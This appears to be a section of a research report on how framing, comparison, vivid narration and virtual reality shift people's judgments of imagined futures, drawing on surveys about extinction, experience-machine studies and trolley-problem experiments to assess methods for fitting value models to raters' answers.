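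In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States a version of this question. The three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, from no catastrophe as best to extinction as worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad. Each participant saw only one of five versions.

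| Version | What was different | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

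All the differences from the control version were statistically significant except the American sterilisation result. Only people who gave the expected ranking answered the second question, and that group was larger in some versions than in others. As a share of all British participants, the figures are 19% for the control version, 39% for salience and 67% for utopia, so the pattern holds.

The control figure of 23% counts only people who think losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the population. Suppose each 1% of the population that dies counts as one unit of badness, and losing the future adds L more. The first gap is then 80 and the second is 20 + L, so the second is larger only if L is more than 60. Someone who chooses the first gap may still think that losing the future is as bad as the deaths of nearly five billion people. The answers give no other information about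 the size of L.

### New facts or a reminder?

The utopia version changed the future that people were judging to a world without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80% of its members. A value model that takes the quality of the future as an input can therefore fit both the 23% and the 77%. Schubert and colleagues also changed the events, in the zebra and sterilisation versions, to test whether people in the control group were concentrating on the immediate deaths. The British results suggest that many were.

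The salience version is the most useful one for studying bias because it did not change the three outcomes. It asked people to remember that humanity could have a long future if it survived and would have none if everyone died. Although the second part is obvious, the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in both countries.

Even so, the reminder also stated that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population, so it did more than redirect attention. Some people in the control group may have assumed that humanity couldn't recover, which would have been a good reason to find the first gap larger. The reminder was also one-sided, since no version asked people to dwell on what each victim loses. Participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

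Schubert and colleagues doubt that the control group's answers reflect people's considered views, because people seem to neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. They also found that participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This difference between participants doesn't show that more thought would change any one person's mind.

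A fairer test of bias would show the same people both wordings, point out that the facts are the same, and ask which answer they stand by. If they say the wording shouldn't have changed their answer, the difference was bias, but if they say the reminder made them notice something they care about, the control answer was the faulty one. Nobody in this study saw both versions, so the salience result could have either explanation.

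The changes made little difference to people with settled views. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the second question in the control version found extinction uniquely bad, as did 35 of 37 in the utopia version. They had presumably thought about the question before, but the researchers recruited them for their commitment to this cause, so their answers can't show what other people would conclude after reflection.

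### Extinction beside healthcare

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report newer surveys from the United States and China. They didn't repeat the comparison of catastrophes, but their results show how much answers depend on what else the question mentions alongside extinction. When they asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. When they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

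The two samples were nearly two years apart and did different tasks, so this isn't a clean reversal. People also disagreed more than the average rank shows. The ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with 2.29 if they had been spread evenly over eight places, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 20%. Among other participants, who had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, the median for extinction was 9.5%. If only the number of lives mattered, the drop should have been far larger, because the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who would make protecting the city the top priority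 at a 50% risk should do the same for the world at a risk of one in 16,000.

The halved threshold had no detectable effect on what people wanted to fund. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64. A developer would conclude that the city question had changed people's values if they learned those values from the thresholds, but not if they learned them from the funding choices.

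The control group in another of Coleman and colleagues' experiments averaged −0.68 on the same kind of scale, where a negative score favours current issues. Those participants estimated the likelihood of extinction just before answering, whereas the participants who averaged 0.54 estimated it afterwards. Writing down a modest probability first might make extinction seem less urgent. This is only a guess, because the samples and some of the wording also differed, and they didn't vary the order within one experiment.

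### Already in the machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real, and asked whether we should plug in for life. He expected readers to refuse, and many philosophers took the refusal as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The experience machine is a one-person version of the machine-run town. V₁ scores only contentment, so it gives plugging in the higher score, while a function like V₂ also counts something other than contentment.

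Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, gave Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 84% chose reality (Weijers, 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in a 2010 experiment, described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, which asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation and to choose whether to unplug. Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine.

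| Where the person is now | The real life on offer | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| In reality (Nozick's question) | Their present life | 84% |
| In the machine (De Brigard) | Not described | 54% |
| In the machine (De Brigard) | A maximum-security prison | 13% |
| In the machine (De Brigard) | A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Half in each (Weijers's Boris) | Much less enjoyable than the machine | 45% |

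The drop from 84% to 54%, about 30 points, is the best measure of how much people's present situation influences their answers. The life on offer matters at least as much, because replacing the prison with Monaco changes the result by 37 points. The two effects are easy to confuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13% as the result of the reversed question, but that figure comes from the prison version alone, and many people would avoid prison whatever they thought of reality.

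The Monaco result is imprecise, though it looks like the strongest evidence for attachment to the present because only half the students chose a life that was both real and wealthy. De Brigard had just 24 students in each group, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The 30-point drop is also a rough estimate, because the 84% comes from different students in another country.

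Weijers's series of scenarios gives a cleaner estimate. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's question and the Boris version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger, and the last 12 to splitting the stranger's life between machine and reality. Only this last step changed the present situation and little else.

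### Is it a bias to prefer the life you have?

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites an experiment in which students were rewarded at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar. They could swap for free, but only about 10% did. If receiving a reward hadn't affected their preferences, about half should have preferred the other one. On this view, status quo bias largely explains why Nozick's readers refused the experience machine.

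The alternative is that people in the reversed scenario are holding on to something valuable. If you have spent your whole life in the machine, the partner and friends you know are there too. Weijers tested this with about 240 Americans in 2018. When offered a permanent place in a machine, 42% thought accepting would be best for them. The figure was 68% when they also learned that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so that staying in reality meant losing them.

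Weijers argued for status quo bias in his earlier papers, but in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) he leaves open whether the preference for familiar people is a bias. De Brigard still gives psychological factors a large role, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason why people refuse Nozick's offer.

People do value reality when all else is equal. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The questionnaire had no box for "it makes no difference", a serious flaw according to the Internet Encyclopedia. Rowland replies that, judging by participants' explanations of their choices, only one of the 73 would have ticked such a box. With the earlier results, this suggests that many people value reality but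 would give it up for enough pleasure. A function fitted to people's answers could represent that by adding a modest bonus for reality to the score for pleasure.

The effect of the rater's starting point is much harder for a value model to represent. The function V gives each future one score, but fitting these answers seems to require a score that also depends on the rater's present life. If most people in an ordinary town refused to move to the machine-run town, and most residents of the machine-run town refused to leave, no single pair of scores for the two towns would fit both groups' answers.

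Some answers reflect neither bias nor values, because people have misread or altered the scenario. The encyclopedia notes that about a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study had ignored part of the description, for instance by worrying that it might break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of other people. Löhr's paper, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, also mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it.

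### The same facts in other words

The experience-machine studies change many things at once, whereas Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman changed only the wording in their 1981 experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% took the certain one.

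Effects are usually smaller than this. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments*, combined 146 experiments that described the same moral choice by its good or its bad results. The average difference between the wordings was 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. At 0.22, if you picked one person from each group at random, the person who saw the more favourable wording would give the more favourable answer about 56% of the time, against 50% if wording had no effect.

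An average effect of that size is tolerable if a value model only has to separate options that raters value very differently. It is a bigger problem when raters are nearly indifferent, as they may often be about unfamiliar futures. Particular wordings can also shift answers by much more than the average, as the disease problem shows.

The order of questions also affects people's answers. In the trolley problem, people are usually more willing to divert a trolley from five people towards one than to push a man in front of it to save the five. Those who judge the pushing case first tend to disapprove of it and then judge diverting the trolley more harshly. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave such pairs of cases in different orders to 324 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The order affected the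 philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

### A dictionary with a torn cover

People also judge an option differently when they see it beside another. Christopher Hsee, who studies decision-making at the University of Chicago, asked people in 1996 what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries:

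| | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee argues that some features mean little without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who saw only one dictionary therefore based their judgment on its cover. People who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries, and were willing to pay more for it. A replication project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), found a similar effect among more than 7,000 people, who rated a gift as more generous when it was an expensive scarf than when it was a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more.

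Descriptions of futures are full of quantities that are hard to judge without a comparison, such as a population of ten billion, a 3% chance of disaster or a civilisation lasting 50,000 years. People can judge a happy family or a burning city on its own. Raters who score one future at a time will therefore probably give too little weight to size, probability and duration, and a value model fitted to their scores will learn to do the same.

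Judging pairs fixes this but introduces its own distortion. Hsee and Jiao Zhang pointed out in 2004 that a comparison can exaggerate differences that people would never notice in use. A shopper comparing two televisions side by side may pay for a slightly sharper picture and then watch only that set at home. People likewise live in only one future, so a rater who sees town populations of 90,000 and 100,000 together may choose by those numbers even if residents wouldn't notice the difference.

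Pairs seem better for features that matter whether or not anyone notices them, such as how many people die, and single judgments for how a life feels from the inside. The pairwise formula can't account for this difference because it gives A the same score no matter what is shown beside it. No single set of scores fits both price columns above, so a developer who mixes single ratings with comparisons will get a ranking that depends on how many of each there are.

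### Does the preference exist before the question?

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a lower chance of a large win. Many people chose the likelier win but set a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the likelier win. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the form of the question shapes the result, because choosing makes people think about the odds while naming a price makes them think about money.

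The other reading is that people do have preferences, and every question measures them with some error. An answer would then have three parts:

$$\text{answer} = V + b_{\text{wording}} + e$$

Here V is the real value, b is the push from a particular wording or order, and e is one rater's random scatter. Asking more people the same question reduces only e. If b varies around zero from one wording to another, using more wordings reduces it too, and the variance of the error in the average is

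$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

with W wordings and n raters divided equally among them. Suppose wording typically shifts an answer by 1 point and raters scatter by 2. With one wording and 1,000 raters, the typical error is still about 1. With ten wordings and one rater for each, it is about 0.7. Ten people would be more informative than a thousand, and the extra cost would be for writing nine more descriptions.

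The easiest way to handle order effects is counterbalancing, which means showing half the raters the options in the opposite order. A study in which GPT-4 rewrote stories about AI and the news did this. Counterbalancing stops an order effect from favouring one option on average, but it doesn't show developers which order gives the better answer.

The disease problem shows how averaging across wordings can mislead. If half the raters see each wording, 47% choose the certain option, and a value model would score the two options almost equally. On the measurement reading, that may be about right. On the construction reading, the average describes neither group, because people who read about lives saved clearly preferred certainty and people who read about deaths clearly preferred the gamble. The average also depends on how many raters see each wording. If two thirds had read about lives saved,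 55% would have chosen the certain option, and the model would have ranked it first instead of second.

Each reading probably holds for some people and some questions. The specialists in existential risk gave nearly the same answer in both versions, as people with a real preference should. Most members of the public had probably never compared an 80% catastrophe with extinction, and half of the British group that got the reminder answered differently from most of the control group. People are least likely to have a ready preference about unfamiliar futures, which is a problem for the method because developers most need to ask about those futures.

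If raters construct their answers, a developer has to choose a procedure and defend it. Health economists in effect do this with the EQ-5D protocol, which keeps their scores comparable. A developer could also have raters judge each future under several wordings and give V a range instead of a single number. If a future's score changed sign with the wording, a system using that range would treat the future as undecided and ask people again before acting on it.

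Telling people to think harder seems to help less than one might hope. In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. The effects of wording and order were no smaller, even among philosophers who reported having a stable opinion beforehand. Coleman and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the chance of an event by its consequences. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5% but did not change their funding priorities.

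People can give the same answer to different wordings of a question and still be wrong. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) had 2,072 people divide resources among several threats to humanity's survival. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chances multiply. If the chances of surviving two threats are 50% and 90%, the chance of surviving both is 45%. Adding ten points to the first raises it to 54%, while adding ten points to the second raises it only to 50%. People gave too little to the threats that humanity was less likely to survive, and other framings that emphasised the chances of survival didn't change this, so averaging over those framings would not have corrected the mistake.

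## Detail and story: how vivid narration changes judgments of imagined events

Unlike a framing effect, adding detail changes the facts of an imagined future. Each new detail rules out some of the ways the future could go, which makes the description less likely to come true, but readers often feel that it becomes more likely.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested how added detail changes probability estimates. They studied 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate for the longer story was more than three times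 as high.

| Plain event | Estimate | The same event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 | 3.1% |

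The forecasters answered the questions about relations and oil, and 245 Canadian students answered the one about the flood.

### Why the longer story can't be the likelier one

Every possible 1983 with an invasion and a break in relations is also a 1983 with a break in relations. The plain event also covers breaks over a spy scandal, a war elsewhere or anything else. In symbols,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B) \times P(A \mid B) \le P(B)$$

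because the probability of A given B is at most 1. If 0.47% was right for the invasion and the break together, the break alone needed at least 0.47%.

Tversky and Kahneman think that adding a cause to a forecast misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are. A forecaster who reads about an invasion thinks diplomatic relations would surely collapse after it, and this raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

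The forecasters can be partly defended, because none of them saw both versions and so none contradicted themselves. The invasion may have reminded one group of a way a break could happen that the other group had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the low estimate for the plain event. But people make the same error when they see both options and learn nothing new from the longer one. When 115 students were asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second. This mistake is much rarer when people are asked for counts of people instead of percentages.

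The error matters for any future told as a story. Suppose a story about the machine-run town contains twenty details, each 90% likely given the ones before it. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Tversky and Kahneman add that it is easy to narrate how a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, while its failure could come from any of many separate mishaps, each unlikely. A rater who reads only the success story may never picture the other outcomes, which together have an 88% chance.

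### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when people supply the story themselves instead of reading a detailed text. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it once makes it come to mind more easily.

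Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest judged the event more likely to happen to them. They also asked some homeowners to imagine themselves enjoying cable television, then a new service, and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

The effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students read about an invented disease. Trying to imagine having it made them think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were concrete, such as headaches, but less likely if they were vague, such as an inflamed liver. Unfamiliar futures are often hard to picture, so asking people to imagine one could make it seem less likely, whatever its actual chances. This may also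 be why the letters from 2050, described earlier, made a good climate future seem better but less likely.

### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling focus on the story's events. They measured it with 15 statements that readers rated from 1 to 7, such as "I could easily picture the events in it taking place".

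Their main story, adapted from a doctor's book about dying, tells of a small girl called Katie whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. Afterwards students answered questions about how often stabbings happen, and others about whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. Green and Brock then split the readers into a more absorbed half and a less absorbed half. The differences between the halves, converted here to standard deviations, were:

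| Experiment | Students | Stabbings are common | Patients need more restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 69 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 274 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Both differences are statistically significant when the three experiments are combined. A single murder is almost no evidence of how common murders are, so the more absorbed readers had no better reason to raise their estimates than the others.

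These comparisons are between different readers, and people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, with a different story, they used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs moved less towards the story.

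Students who thought the story came from a fiction magazine were about as absorbed as those who thought it came from a newspaper, and they ended up with about the same beliefs. A developer therefore can't expect the label "hypothetical" to stop a narrated future from changing what raters believe about the real future.

One reason may be that absorbed readers argue back less. In their review *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) cite a meta-analysis in which stories met less resistance than other messages, even when they were obviously meant to persuade. They also describe experiments by Krause and Rucker in which weak arguments were more persuasive when told as a story, while strong ones were more persuasive as plain facts. This is a problem for a method of judging futures, because it makes a future with good reasons behind it harder to tell from one without.

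### How large is the effect?

Braddock and Dillard's (2016) *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* combined earlier experiments. The correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was 0.17 for beliefs, across 7,376 people, and 0.19 for attitudes. Exposure to a story therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in beliefs.

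*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger analysis, covering 77 experiments on films, television and radio. Compared with people who got no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved towards the story's position by 0.32 standard deviations in their beliefs and 0.28 in their attitudes. This means the average audience member agrees with the story more than about 62% of the comparison group do. The effects were about as large after a delay, but smaller in field experiments than in laboratory and online ones.

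Rahmani and colleagues also looked at 14 comparisons between a story and a plain message with equivalent content. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't significant for any kind of outcome. With only 14 comparisons, a modest advantage could easily go undetected. Still, the result suggests that much of a story's influence comes from the information in it, so a dry report of the same events may influence people nearly as much.

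### Stories about AI, and about one's own life

Several studies have tested stories about AI. For an honours thesis led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about a risk from AI, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every text raised concern, and texts about one identifiable victim raised it significantly more than texts that used statistics to show the scale of the problem.

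Vivid narration may sway specialists less than other people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had each AI expert read one of four passages and compared their views before and after. One passage was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Responses to these two were similar, and no passage had a clearly significant effect. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study would probably have missed an effect of typical size.

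Added detail does not always change people's judgments. In a 2024 survey reported by UC Merced, Americans were told that AI would threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and those given the near dates were not significantly more alarmed.

In the most elaborate experiments, people write about their own lives under a possible future, using a program built for *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The program asks about the person's circumstances, uses a language model to write a plausible opening, and suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the future was a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same topic or used the program to write about something unrelated, such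 as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of writing about one's own life, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, against reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, against reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

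The program made both futures feel close, but it changed people's views on satellite policy much more than their views on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the funding experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the topic but hardly rose among the rest. If the researchers are right, a vivid story will sway raters most when they are judging futures they have thought little about.

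The comparison with the expert's story tests more than vividness. For science funding, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so the two groups read about different events. The program's story also assumed that funding cuts would cause a 14-month wait, one of the claims a voter would want to dispute. Some participants did dispute it, and some found the satellite story "too doomsday to be believable". A bare description gives a reader fewer such claims to reject.

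The researchers told the program not to describe thoughts or feelings, because early users had objected when it finished a sentence like "I was..." with an emotion they didn't have. This rule could be useful for anyone who writes futures for raters, although whoever sets the scenario still decides what happens in it.

### Would we want it after seeing everything vividly?

The experiments show that vividness changes judgments, but they can't show whether it improves them. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that it does. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Calling something good then means that people would rationally want it. Philosophers call theories of this kind full-information accounts of value.

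A smoker may know the statistics on lung disease and feel nothing, then spend an afternoon on a ward and want to stop. The statistics are the same, but it seems natural to say that the smoker now understands them. On this view, a rich description of a future is a better guide to people's values than a thin one, and Russell's two complete films would be close to ideal.

David Velleman replied in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that the facts don't determine how to represent them. The same facts can be put into words or pictures, or into different vocabularies, and each version may move a person differently. Brandt's test therefore has no single result until somebody picks a version. For example, two accurate and vivid films of the machine-run town could push a viewer toward opposite judgments without creating any false beliefs. One might follow a mother who is home by three every afternoon,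 and the other a man who has an idea for the park and can find nobody to bring it to.

The simplest answer for Brandt's defenders is to show the viewer every version, but there is no complete list of versions, and the last or most shocking one might outweigh the rest. Another answer is to let each person picture things in whatever way comes naturally. That gives a definite result, but a smoker who thinks in numbers would then have no reason to visit the ward.

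A better reply accepts part of the objection. If someone prefers the ordinary town after every fair version anyone can think of, Velleman's point doesn't undermine the theory. If the preference keeps changing with the version, perhaps neither town is better for that person, and a theory of value should leave the question open. This reply saves the theory for clear cases, but it needs a standard for which versions are fair. Vividness can't be that standard, since propaganda can be vivid too.

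David Sobel raised a different objection in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and nobody can live several lives without each affecting how they experience the next. Erasing the memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end would avoid this, but it is unclear why anyone should trust the preferences of a person who had just received several lifetimes of memories at once. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives, which may be true of an Amish person who has never seen another way of life. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that taking in so much information would change a person's character, so the resulting preferences would be somebody else's.

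Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory partly answers Rosati's point. Railton asks what a fully informed version of you would want you, as you are now, to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie, who isn't thirsty, would want him to want clear liquids. The adviser can have a different character and still give good advice, as a doctor does. But Lonnie's case is easy because both versions of him want him to recover. When the question is whether having a say matters more than contentment, the adviser's changed character may decide the answer, and Velleman's problem returns, because somebody still has to choose how to inform the adviser.

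### Thin descriptions hide forecasts

A developer can't avoid the problem by keeping descriptions short. Raters fill the gaps, and they fill them with their own guesses about what would happen. If raters are consistent, the score they give a thinly described future F is an average over the detailed ways it could go:

$$V(F) = \sum_i P(d_i \mid F)\, V(d_i)$$

Here each $d_i$ is one complete version of the future, and $P(d_i \mid F)$ is how likely the rater thinks that version is, given the description $F$. Suppose two raters read only that machines run a town whose people are content. Both would give 8 to a version in which the machines go on serving people well, and −10 to one in which the machines later neglect people who can no longer take back control. The raters differ only in how likely they think each version is.

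| | Chance that it goes well | Score for the thin description | Choice against an ordinary town worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 | Machine-run town |
| Pessimist | 60% | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8 | Ordinary town |

The raters disagree only about machines, but the value model would record a disagreement about values. A detailed story in which everything goes well would remove the disagreement, because both raters would answer 8. But that 8 applies only to the story. If the developer uses it as the score for machine-run towns in general, the score will leave out the chance of neglect, and raters who feel that the detailed story is the likely outcome won't notice the omission.

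It helps to ask separately how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Forecasters can estimate the probability from a short, plain description, preferably as a count, such as how many of 100 similar towns would end up neglected. Raters can then judge the detailed versions on the assumption that each one happens. Questions about concern or support for a policy mix the two judgments. If someone thinks a future has a 10% chance and is 50 points bad, its expected harm is 5. A story that doubles either the felt probability or the felt badness raises the expected harm to 10, so the answer doesn't show which one changed. The developer could check the probability against a forecast but has no such check on the badness, and the higher badness rating might even be the better one if the reader had never pictured the harm before.

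To test judgments of how bad the events are, a developer can vary the point of view as well as the wording and see how much the scores change. The same events could first be told from the points of view of the mother and the man with the idea for the park. If one language model writes all the versions, though, a small spread in scores could mean either that the judgment is stable or that the versions are nearly the same story.

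## Text against immersion: moral dilemmas in virtual reality

Virtual reality shows raters a scene that readers would have to imagine, and lets them act in it. This might bring their judgment closer to the one they would make if the future were real. Psychologists have compared text and virtual reality using the trolley problem. Many people who refuse on paper to sacrifice one person to save several others make the sacrifice in virtual reality.

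### The same dilemma in two media

Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, gave volunteers four dilemmas twice, once as text and once as animated scenes on a large monitor, on average 102 days apart. In one dilemma, a train is heading for two or five people, and the volunteer can divert it towards one. In the text version, volunteers judged whether diverting the train was appropriate. In the animated version, they had ten seconds to press a button and then watched for eight seconds as the train ran somebody over. The 34 people in the analysis chose the sacrifice in 76% of the text dilemmas and 95% of the animated ones.

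The animated dilemmas also raised skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, compared with control scenes where the single person could be saved by sacrificing some empty boxes. The text dilemmas did not. Patil and colleagues had predicted that the arousal would produce more refusals to sacrifice someone. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, quick emotional reactions stop people from causing harm, while slower calculation leads them to accept a sacrifice.

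The order of the sessions may also have mattered. Of the 19 people who read the text first, 11 chose the sacrifice more often in the animated scenes and nobody chose it less often. Of the 15 who started with the scenes, 10 made the same number of sacrifices in both formats. Acting in a scene may have changed how people later read the text, although the difference between the two orders fell just short of statistical significance.

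*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used a harder case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a footbridge. Each participant either read the dilemma as text or experienced it through a headset. Among 40 students, 10% of the text group said they would push him and 20% said it would be acceptable, but 70% of the headset group pushed him. Among 60 members of the public, the corresponding figures were 10%, 10% and 63%. Heart rate rose by about five beats a minute in the headset groups and barely changed in the text groups. But people whose heart rate rose more were no more or less likely to push.

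The pairwise formula from the start of this report shows what a value model would learn from these answers. The score lead in the table is how many points higher the sacrifice scores than doing nothing.

| Study | Chose the sacrifice in text | Score lead | Chose it in the scene | Score lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, diverting a threat | 76% | +1.2 | 95% | +2.9 |
| Francis and colleagues, students, pushing a man | 10% | −2.2 | 70% | +0.8 |
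| Francis and colleagues, public, pushing a man | 10% | −2.2 | 63% | +0.5 |

In the first row, the same option leads in both media, but by different margins. In the footbridge dilemma, the leading option depends on the medium, so a developer's choice of medium would also determine the verdict.

### Was it the immersion?

More than the medium changed. The text groups judged an action, while the headset groups had to perform it or stand by. People on the virtual footbridge also heard prompts that the text groups did not. A voice told them, "If you're going to push him, do it now, but it is your choice", and the people on the tracks shouted for help. Francis and colleagues did rule out an effect of the joystick by having people answer text dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, which made no difference.

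Later work suggests that the effect is real but varies a lot. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and finds a general trend towards sacrificing the few in virtual reality. It lists four later footbridge experiments, in which between 43% and 75% of people pushed in virtual reality, and between 6% and 41% approved of pushing when the dilemma was presented as text. In two of the four, the gap was only 12 or 13 percentage points.

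Nobody has a good explanation for why people choose to sacrifice someone more often in virtual reality than in text. Patil and colleagues suggested that seeing the victims makes their deaths feel worse, enough to outweigh people's reluctance to cause harm. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a test of this idea in which making the victims easier to see and hear did not change people's choices, though only 36 people took part. Bodily measures don't explain the difference either, because greater arousal went with fewer sacrifices in one study, more in another, and had no link to them in several others.

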